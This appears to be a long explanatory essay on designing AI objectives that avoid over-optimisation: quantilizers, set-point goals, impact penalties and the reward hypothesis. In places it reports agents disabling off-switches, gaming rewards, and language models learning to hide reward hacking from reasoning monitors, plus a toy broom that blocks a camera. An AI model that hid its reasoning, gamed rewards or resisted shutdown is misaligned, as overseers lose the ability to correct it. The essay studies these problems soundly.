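One remedy is to prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low. The gamble between 0 and 20 has a variance of 100, while a certain 10 has a variance of 0. Another remedy is to use events as metrics, so that each expected total becomes a probability. If the event is "the broom delivers between 9 and 11 litres", the gamble has no chance of achieving it. A user could also ask for at least a 95% chance that the cauldron is full and at most a 1% chance that the workshop floods, in which case the aspiration set is [0.95, 1] × [0, 0.01].

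An agent can still take its steady 10 litres from the wrong place, such as the village's fire buckets. The guarantee covers only the metrics, and many harmful policies may score the same on them as harmless ones. Dima and colleagues suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions makes an agent safer, since a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. That is plausible when most ways of meeting the target are harmless, but it fails when harmful ways are common, as they might be if the target is difficult or people are likely to get in the way. Even a modest target can lead to serious conflict if the surest way to reach it is to stop anyone from interfering.

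The algorithm leaves the agent much freedom in choosing candidate actions, and Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to apply further safety criteria. One is to stay close to a default policy, perhaps learned by watching people do similar tasks. Another is to avoid states with a high "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there if it malfunctioned or tried to. Formally, it is the highest entropy that any policy could give to the sequence of future states. An agent at a switchboard whose eight buttons lead to eight different endings has a disordering potential of 3 bits, while an agent in a corridor with one exit has 0 bits. The measure doesn't depend on whether the endings are good or bad, so the corridor would still have 0 bits if it led to a flood.

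Dima and colleagues advise against minimising these criteria, since that would bring back the dangers of optimisation. They would instead combine the criteria in a weighted sum to give each action a loss g(a), and choose actions with probability proportional to e^(−βg(a)). Actions with a higher loss are less likely but still possible, and a larger β makes the agent favour low-loss actions more strongly. Dima and colleagues have not shown that these criteria prevent harm in practice.

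### Quantilizers

Another approach limits how far the agent departs from behaviour people already trust. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such agents and called them quantilizers. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer needs a base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions a person might take.

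The main attraction is a bound on harm, which follows from a short argument. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up what remains by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is

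Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × the base distribution's expected harm

Nobody has to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. It is enough that the base distribution rarely causes it.

Suppose that the base distribution describes how apprentices fetch water, and that one time in 10,000 an apprentice diverts a stream through the workshop, causing €5,000 of damage. The apprentices' expected damage is then €0.50. If utility is litres delivered, the stream ranks first, and the quantilizer does as badly as the bound allows:

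| Fraction q | Chance of diverting the stream | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 10,000 | €0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | €5 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | €50 |
| 0.0001 | Certain | €5,000 |

Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more utility under the same guarantee, because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the limit D(a)/q permits and gives none to the rest.

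Quantilizers also address Armstrong's argument that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely do. If one in a million base actions builds a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

### Where the bound gives little protection

The same arithmetic limits how useful a quantilizer can be. Its chance of success, like its expected harm, can be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If people succeed at a task one time in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of two in a million or less to succeed half the time. Even at two in a million, its expected harm can be up to 500,000 times that of the base distribution. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well.

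Repetition weakens the bound too. If an agent quantilizes three decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as before. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computation is not the main obstacle, at least in finite environments.

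A harder problem is where to get the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked each apple, whereas a strong optimiser might end up choosing only among bad ones. But the comparison assumes the heap is mostly sound, and the paper leaves open where such trusted distributions come from. A record of human actions may also be a poor guide once a machine performs those actions faster or in new circumstances.

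The bound also relies on the unstated part of the objective being a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the designer's true reward into an explicit part, which the agent uses to rank actions, and an implicit part, which the designer left out. Suppose half of the demonstrations have hidden benefits of 100 and the other half have hidden harms of 100, for an average of 0. If the harmful half ranks higher on the explicit reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 copies only the harmful demonstrations and loses 100 on average. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, pure optimisation or pure imitation has the better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

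Even imitation needs demonstrators who avoid the hidden harms reasonably well. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to mention some failures but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward was misleading. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line but earned reward for its distance to the right. In the second, a robot had to hop forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from 901 human attempts at the car task, 3,835 at the robot task and 380 at pinball.

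On all three tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learner earned a high explicit reward by exploiting the flaw and did badly on the true objective. The quantilizers did better than the learner. The one with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, one of the tasks where they did worse, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would help. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

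*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is sceptical of this family of methods. It expects them to reduce performance significantly and not to be cost-effective, because they restrict the agent's planning everywhere, not only where it would cause harm. It reports better results from limiting how far ahead the agent plans, which prevented language-model agents from gaming their reward over several steps.

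### Objectives that fall on both sides of a target

A designer can also leave the agent as a maximiser and change what it maximises. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a utility that peaks at a target ω:

u = −|ω − G|

Here G is the return. With a target of 10 litres, an agent that delivers 10 litres scores 0, one that delivers 8 or 12 scores −2, and one that delivers 5,000 scores −4,990. Vamplew and colleagues have in mind cases such as several agents gathering a shared resource, where an agent that takes more than it needs leaves less for the others.

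A gentler change is to make each extra litre worth less than the last. With several objectives, this can lead an agent to switch to another once the first is doing well. With a single objective, the agent still maximises, because every extra litre still adds some utility. The agent has a reason to stop only if utility falls at some point.

Whether this objective permits the gamble between 0 and 20 depends on the order of two operations. The designer can work out the average return first and then apply the utility function, or can apply the function to each possible return and then average the results. The two methods score the same policies differently when the target is 10:

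| Policy | Utility of the average return | Average utility of the returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 litres for certain | 0 | 0 |
| 8 or 12 litres, at even odds | 0 | −2 |
| 0 or 20 litres, at even odds | 0 | −10 |
| 12 litres for certain | −2 | −2 |

Vamplew and colleagues recommend the first method when only the average over many episodes matters and the second when each episode matters. The first method has the same weakness as setting a target for the expected total, because it scores the wild gamble and the reliable policy equally.

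The second method makes learning harder. The tenth litre the broom delivers raises its utility by 1, but the eleventh lowers it by 1. The value of an action therefore depends on earlier rewards, while standard algorithms are designed on the assumption that it doesn't. Designers usually fix this by including past rewards in the state description, which gives the agent more to learn. They also sometimes add extra rewards to guide learning, and these may now change which policy is best.

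A set-point objective removes the broom's reason to deliver 5,000 litres, but the broom could still gain by measuring the water again, as it could with a pass/fail objective. The set-point objective also doesn't restrict how the broom gets its water.

Vamplew and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure of the right target could train policies for several values of ω at once. People could then compare how the policies behave before choosing one.

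### Language models given set points

Living things keep many quantities, such as temperature, water and blood sugar, near set points at once, which biologists call homeostasis. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could do the same when asked. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple simulations that ran for 100 steps, with ten trials of each.

In the homeostasis tasks, the model had to keep one or two quantities near a target of 100, with a tolerance band of 10. At each step, the quantities rose or fell at random by a few units. The model chose how much to add to each but couldn't subtract, so the right response to an excess was to add nothing and wait. When there were two quantities, the model received a separate reward for each. In another task, the model had to build up two totals with diminishing returns, so a balanced pair scored better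 than a lopsided one. In the last task, it harvested food from a stock that grew back more slowly when little was left.

Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two quantities, both sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini responded sensibly for about forty steps, then kept adding to the second quantity even though it was already too high, and finished 227 above the target. In another, it added 15, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount by five, with few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. That quantity ended 10,978 above its target of 100, while the model still kept the other within a few units of its target.

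The balancing task produced a similar collapse. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting ten units between the two totals, but from the eleventh step it gave everything to the first. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about the need for balance improved performance but didn't prevent such failures. In one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still finished with totals of 125 and 1,105. When harvesting food, Claude tended to take too much for the stock to recover well, while GPT-4o mini often took too little and fell into a repeating pattern.

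Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret the results as evidence that language models can drift towards maximising a single quantity, even when they seem to understand a more balanced task. It is hard to tell how common this is, because they published selected examples of failure and the raw logs but no overall failure rates. In their abstract they describe the failures as emerging reliably, but in *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, their plan for follow-up work, they describe models as "occasionally" flipping into this behaviour. Both models were small and dated from 2024, and were much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The experiments also tested whether a model follows a set point described in words, which is different from training an agent on a set-point utility.

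The cause is also uncertain. Training may leave models with a habit of maximising when they are unsure what to do. Another hypothesis is that a model increasingly copies the pattern of its own recent actions and pays less attention to its instructions. The run of 15, 20, 25 and so on fits this second hypothesis well, since it looks like the continuation of a number sequence. The models had plenty of room left in their context windows (the text they can take into account at once), so they hadn't run out of memory. A later version of *BioBlue* proposes the copying hypothesis but leaves open why the failures appear only when there is more than one objective.

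Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that developers add rewards together during training. In a plain sum, ten units of one good and none of the other score the same as five of each, so training does not favour balance. They suggest using utility functions that flatten out or peak at a target, which would make balance the best strategy, but they have not yet tested this.

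## How does an agent weigh its goal against a penalty?

A designer who worries about side effects can subtract a penalty for them from the agent's objective. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the result as

U = u − μR

Here u scores the goal, and the penalty R measures how much the agent changes the world. The exchange rate μ sets how much of the goal the agent will give up to avoid one unit of penalty. The penalty is meant to make even a powerful AI with a crude goal behave modestly. Told to make paperclips, it would make a few more than usual and leave the rest of the world alone, because the penalty for seizing factories would outweigh the gain from extra paperclips. The agent is still a maximiser, but of U, so its behaviour depends on how large the two terms can get.

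### Why the goal needs a ceiling

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound and R to have none. Suppose that u runs from 0 to 1, and that an agent that does nothing gets u = 0 and R = 0, so U = 0. Any plan with μR above 1 then has a negative U, even if it achieves the goal perfectly, so the agent does better by doing nothing. The agent will therefore accept an impact of at most 1/μ. The designer can work out this limit without knowing which plans the agent will think of.

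If u has no ceiling, there is no such limit, and a plan that scores highly enough can outweigh any penalty. Suppose μ is 0.1 and flooding the workshop has an R of 50, so the penalty is 5. A broom that scores 1 for a full cauldron gets at most 1 − 5 = −4 by diverting a stream through the workshop, while one that scores a point per litre gets 5,000 − 5 = 4,995 if the stream delivers 5,000 litres.

Armstrong and Levinstein ask that u have an upper bound and also that a score close to the maximum be fairly easy to reach, because a bound is not sufficient by itself. Suppose u is the number of paperclips divided by a trillion, and stops rising at 1. Ten paperclips add almost nothing to u, so only an enormous project could raise it enough to outweigh a noticeable penalty. A satisfiable goal such as a full cauldron meets both requirements, since one bucket already brings the broom's score to 0.99.

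The limit of 1/μ applies to expected impact, so an agent may still accept a small chance of a very large impact. With μ at 0.1, a disaster with an R of 1,000 has a penalty of 100. A plan with a 0.5% chance of that disaster has an expected penalty of 0.5, and it can still score higher than doing nothing.

### When the next bucket stops being worth its price

A penalty on effort gives the pass/fail broom a reason to stop. Suppose each bucket carries a penalty of 0.001. Each bucket after the first halves the probability the broom assigns to failure. The fourth raises the probability of success by 0.00125, more than the penalty, but the fifth would raise it by only 0.000625, so the broom stops after four. Its score is 0.99875 − 0.004 = 0.99475, and a fifth bucket would lower it to 0.994375.

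Suppose a broom gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.001 for each bucket it pours. It gains 0.999 from every bucket, including the millionth, so it never stops. Raising the penalty per bucket makes no difference until it exceeds 1, at which point the broom pours nothing. A penalty that grows faster than the number of buckets can make the broom pour some and then stop. If the total penalty for n buckets is 0.001 × n², the 500th bucket adds 0.999 to the penalty and the 501st adds 1.001, so the broom stops at 500. That number depends entirely on the penalty the designer chose, and with a penalty ten times smaller the broom would pour 5,000.

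The pass/fail broom is much less sensitive to such mistakes. It pours exactly one bucket at any penalty between 0.005 and 0.99, so the designer could be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred and see the same behaviour. At a penalty of one millionth, it pours 14 buckets.

The penalty covers only what R measures. If R counts buckets, a broom that diverts a stream incurs no penalty. If the stream has a 99.5% chance of filling the cauldron, diverting it scores 0.995, slightly more than using four buckets. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein want R to measure impact in general, although the designer must still choose the penalty's weight, μ.

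### Too high, too low, and nothing in between

Suppose carrying buckets has an impact of 2, because the floor gets wet, while diverting the stream has an impact of 50. As before, the buckets deliver 100 litres with a 96% chance of success, and the stream delivers 5,000 litres. The cauldron is now too heavy to knock over, so the stream now has a 99.5% chance of success. Each broom can also do nothing, for a score of 0.

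| Exchange rate μ | Broom that scores 1 for a full cauldron | Broom that scores 1 per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Diverts the stream | Diverts the stream |
| 0.01 | Carries buckets | Diverts the stream |
| 1 | Does nothing | Diverts the stream |
| 99 | Does nothing | Diverts the stream |
| 101 | Does nothing | Does nothing |

The pass/fail broom does what its owner wants when μ is between about 0.0007 and 0.48. Below that range, the penalty is too small to stop it flooding the workshop for an extra 3.5 percentage points. Above it, the penalty for even a wet floor outweighs the value of a full cauldron. No such range exists for the litres broom, because the gain from using buckets exceeds the penalty only when μ is below 50, and at every such rate the stream scores far higher.

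A cautious designer might start with a very large μ and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe because nobody knows how fast to reduce it. The designer might take a million steps through the range where the agent does nothing, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. The litres broom goes straight from doing nothing to dangerous behaviour as μ falls below 100.

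A satisfiable goal avoids the jump only if some plan with little impact achieves it. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that there may be no such plan for an advanced AI, because even the news that it had done something might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If every useful action has a large impact, the agent must either do nothing or change a great deal.

### Reading the exchange rate from a reward function

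Many reward functions contain exchange rates that nobody chose deliberately. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to find them. It reverses the method that gave Sam's black coffee a utility, which derived the number from a person's attitude to a gamble. The tester starts with the reward function's existing numbers and works out which gambles an agent maximising them would accept.

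The tester needs a safe option, a risky option that succeeds and a risky option that fails. For a self-driving car these are staying parked, completing the trip and crashing halfway. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which the reward function rates taking the risk exactly as highly as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 per kilometre and −100 per crash on a trip of 10 kilometres. Staying parked earns 0, completing the trip earns 10, and crashing halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p − 95(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 95/105, or about 90.5%. At that probability, the car completes 9.5 trips for each crash and, counting the 5 kilometres before the crash, travels 100 kilometres per crash. Driving therefore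 has a higher expected reward than staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. A designer who wanted at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes would have to set the penalty at 500,000.

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to compare outcomes. Seven of those nine reward functions scored a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked, so an agent maximising them would choose a drive that was certain to end in a collision over not driving. The other two scored staying parked higher, but the indifference test showed that they also allowed too many crashes. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American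 aged 16 or 17.

That estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash rate for the age group by 37 to allow for alcohol, but a better estimate would not close a gap of 2,000 times. The nine reward functions came from research projects, and one was for a racing video game, so the results do not describe the cars that companies later put on the road.

The design process helps explain the numbers. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. Trial and error produces a crash penalty that helps a particular algorithm learn, and that penalty may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

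A heavy penalty causes trouble in training because a beginner crashes often, and a learner that receives the full penalty each time may settle on never moving. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a reasonably good driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward function then still has the intended trade-off between crashing and reaching the goal.

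A reward function can also omit a harm, which leaves it with no penalty, or count it twice, which makes the penalty too large. For example, a car penalised for both collisions and repairs is penalised twice for the same dented door. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which would at least make the trade-offs visible. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1 and deaths were the only cost, a car using this value should drive only if it expected fewer than one death per 11.6 million kilometres.

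A pass/fail goal that includes safety can still give an agent no reason to avoid harm when the alternative is failing anyway. Knox and colleagues mention one such goal, reaching the destination without a collision, as a case that a weighted sum can't express. If success scores 1 and everything else scores 0, crashing and staying parked both score 0. The indifference point is p = 0, so the car would choose to drive if it had any chance of arriving safely. Designers may therefore prefer to treat safety as a limit or a first priority instead of a penalty to weigh against the goal.

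### Impact compared with a world without the agent

A general measure of impact needs something to compare the world with. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare what it predicts if the signal got through with what it predicts if it didn't.

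The two worlds will always differ, because every action moves atoms around and the effects spread. Some of these differences look important. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that vote. Any number of small events could have swung such a close election, and the AI could not have predicted the effect. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, so they compare probabilities calculated in advance.

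Their first proposal describes the world by a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values, V, defines a class of possible worlds, and the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any class:

R = max over V of |P(V, given that the AI is on) − P(V, given that the AI is off)|

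Armstrong and Levinstein argue that, with enough variables, an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. The AI only needs to estimate how its actions would change the variables' probabilities, so nobody has to measure the variables themselves.

This formula has two weaknesses. R can't exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities, so if u can reach 1, the penalty can outweigh the whole goal only if μ is above 1. The formula can also miss very large changes. Suppose that without the AI there are a million equally likely classes of future, and that the AI replaces them with a million different ones, also equally likely. No class's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is one in a million. Adding variables makes this worse by dividing the futures into more classes. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that other ways of combining the differences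 might work.

Another proposal is to take many different utility functions and check whether knowing that the AI was on would change the expected value of any of them by much. A further proposal equates low impact with being undetectable. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had little effect on the world. Impact is then measured by the share of all the data about some future period that an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on. A larger share means a lower impact.

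Some jobs require a large impact, which a strict penalty rules out. An AI with such a penalty would refuse to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving the planet has an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest splitting the job between two AIs that can't observe each other. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each measures its impact as if the other were off. The laser would miss if either AI were off, so each can give the right coordinate and still count its own impact as low. Conversely, many AIs that each have a low impact might together have a large one.

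### Impact as a change in what the agent could do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid describing the whole world. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent could get on the i-th of them after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

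Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ × Penalty/Scale, where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose an agent could score 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals if it waits, but 10, 3 and 5 if it pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it back out. The penalty for pushing is 0 + 5 + 1 = 6. Dividing this by the scale of 24 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17. If the agent can walk around the crate in two extra steps, a discount factor of 0.996 reduces a reward of 1 by less than 0.01. The agent therefore leaves the crate alone, even though nobody specified that crates matter.

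A penalty that compares the world with its starting state would penalise the agent for natural changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted gives it an incentive to undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have done anyway. On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Daniel Filan gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then might kill as many people as the disease would have. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step, so a vase that the agent has already rescued no longer counts against it.

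The penalty applies to increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases. An agent that is about to be shut down can keep its abilities by disabling its off-switch. A penalty on decreases alone would allow this, because shutdown would leave the agent with no abilities, and disabling the switch counts as an increase compared with that.

### A test in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves from square to square for up to 20 steps. Each offered a reward of 1 for completing a task and a chance to cause a side effect that the reward didn't account for. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The main agent had a perfect model of its environment,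 looked nine steps ahead, and used 30 random auxiliary reward functions.

The table shows which agents achieved the best available result in each world. "Relative reachability" is an earlier measure that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
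| Attainable utility preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, penalising only losses of ability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Each change to the design brought back at least one failure, which suggests that the choice of comparison matters as much as the idea of preserving abilities. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their comparison and penalised increases. A version of their agent that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled its off-switch because it compared only one step ahead, and disabling the switch changes little until shutdown.

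Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate. On AXRP, Turner attributed this to abilities tending to rise and fall together. A destroyed agent can't pursue any goal, and a faster one can pursue most goals better. Preserving an agent's ability to do arbitrary things therefore tends to preserve its ability to do what its designers really wanted. Turner said that a single random goal was enough in later work in larger environments.

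The experiment also shows how the exchange rate, λ, affects the agent's behaviour. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished a task that ended the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary ability to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative. When λ was small, the agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does useful work, which is the procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein distrust. In these gridworlds, the designer knows from the scaling where the useful range begins, and every world except the one with the off-switch has a harmless way to complete the task, but neither condition is guaranteed in other environments.

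*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the exchange rate automatically. The method raises the rate after a bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, so that the long-run frequency of bad outcomes stays near a chosen target. It suits harms that people can tolerate a few times, but not a disaster that nobody could correct afterwards.

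Even a well-chosen baseline can give the wrong result. Filan describes a robot that opens a door on its way out of a house, letting in a wind that will break a vase unless the robot closes the door again. Compared with doing nothing once the door is open, closing it preserves the robot's ability to do things with the vase, so it counts as a change and is penalised. Turner had no clean way to separate this case from those in which the robot should leave events alone. Filan also observes that the penalty measures changes in the robot's abilities, while people care about their own. Turner answers that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. This answer works better for broken vases than for harms such as reading someone's private letters, which may leave all the robot's options open.

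Turner also doubts that firms would keep the exchange rate high. Competition would push companies to allow their AIs slightly more impact if that let them get more from the AIs, and one company that went too far could cause serious harm.

### Penalties that reach only what is detected

So far R has stood for the real impact or harm. In practice, an agent is penalised only for what a detector registers. If the detector registers a fraction d of the harm, the effective exchange rate falls from μ to μd, and the agent can lower its penalty by reducing d as well as by doing less harm. Suppose a broom is penalised 0.2 for each puddle that a camera records, mopping up a puddle takes 0.05 in effort, and closing a shutter over the camera takes 0.01. The broom will close the shutter and leave the puddle, because that takes less effort than mopping and avoids the same penalty.

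Armstrong and Levinstein's agent calculates the penalty R itself, using its own system for estimating probabilities. If it altered that system, it might lower R without reducing its impact. An agent committed to low impact should not want to do this, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not find that argument fully reassuring.

Training can create the same problem without the agent planning it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

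In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run, the model used 61% fewer terms related to hacking, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. The penalty affected the model's wording much more than its conduct. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, how much the model talked about hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to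 any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

OpenAI had found something similar by experiment. In its paper *CoT Monitoring*, one language model read another's reasoning during coding tasks and flagged reward hacking. This could work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward improved the model as long as the optimisation was light. But with enough optimisation pressure, the model learned to hide its intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the result in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic applying similar pressure by accident, and warns that later models could partly inherit the concealment if developers begin their training with the affected reasoning.

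Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer can still penalise a hack that appears in the solution itself. The reasoning then remains available as a separate check, and a model gets no extra penalty for mentioning a shortcut there.

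## When can preferences be written as a single reward?

Subtracting a penalty from a goal assumes that one number can represent everything the designer cares about. In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made a general version of this claim, called the reward hypothesis. It says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If the hypothesis is true, a designer can in principle give an agent any goal by choosing the right rewards; otherwise, there are some goals that no reward function can capture.

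In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify five axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for the claim to hold, but they neither confirm nor refute the claim itself. Four of the axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which gave Sam's drinks their utilities, and the fifth concerns time.

### The five axioms

The axioms apply to preferences over histories. A history is a sequence of steps, each consisting of something the agent observes and something it does. Because chance affects which history occurs, a person also has to compare prospects, which give each possible history a probability.

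Completeness allows Sam to be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but not to have no answer at all.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences, such as preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate and chocolate to an apple. No three numbers could represent these preferences, because each number would have to be larger than the next, and the last larger than the first.

Independence concerns gambles that share a possible result. Suppose Sam prefers an apple to a banana, and the robot offers a choice of two coin tosses. Both give chocolate on heads, but on tails one gives an apple and the other a banana. Under independence, Sam must prefer the toss with the apple, however the coin is weighted. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains why this seems reasonable. Suppose the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. Sam's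 choice matters only if the coin shows tails, and in that case Sam will be glad to have chosen the apple.

Continuity requires a break-even point, like the 70% chance that fixed the utility of Sam's black coffee. Suppose Sam prefers coffee to tea, and tea to a scalded hand. There must then be some probability of a scald at which Sam is indifferent between a certain tea and a gamble between coffee and a scald. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, and tea has a utility of 0 and coffee a utility of 1, the utility of a scald follows:

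0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × u(scald) = 0, so u(scald) = −9,999

Avoiding one scald is therefore worth giving up 9,999 upgrades from tea to coffee. Continuity guarantees an exchange rate like this between any two goods. Someone who would not accept even the tiniest risk of a scald to get a better drink has no break-even point and so violates continuity. Such absolute priorities break continuity, and limits on expected harm can break both continuity and independence.

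The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different prospects. The step must multiply the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step, but not on what follows it. If t is the step, and A and B are any two prospects, then

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means "first t, then A". Bowling and colleagues phrase the axiom in terms of gambles, so that it doesn't presuppose a utility function. Suppose a coin decides whether Sam sees a comedy or a thriller, and one of the two films has a queue. If γ for queuing is 1, Sam must not care which film has the queue, because either way there is an even chance of each film and an even chance of queuing.

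Because γ is never negative, a step can shrink or erase a difference between two prospects but can't reverse it. A taste for variety breaks this rule. If Sam prefers tea at lunch after coffee at breakfast, but coffee at lunch after tea at breakfast, then breakfast reverses Sam's preference between the two lunches. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a closely related axiom, memorylessness, which requires that preferences between futures starting from the same state don't depend on the past.

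### The reward that follows

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that ranking prospects by expected utility matches the preferences, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

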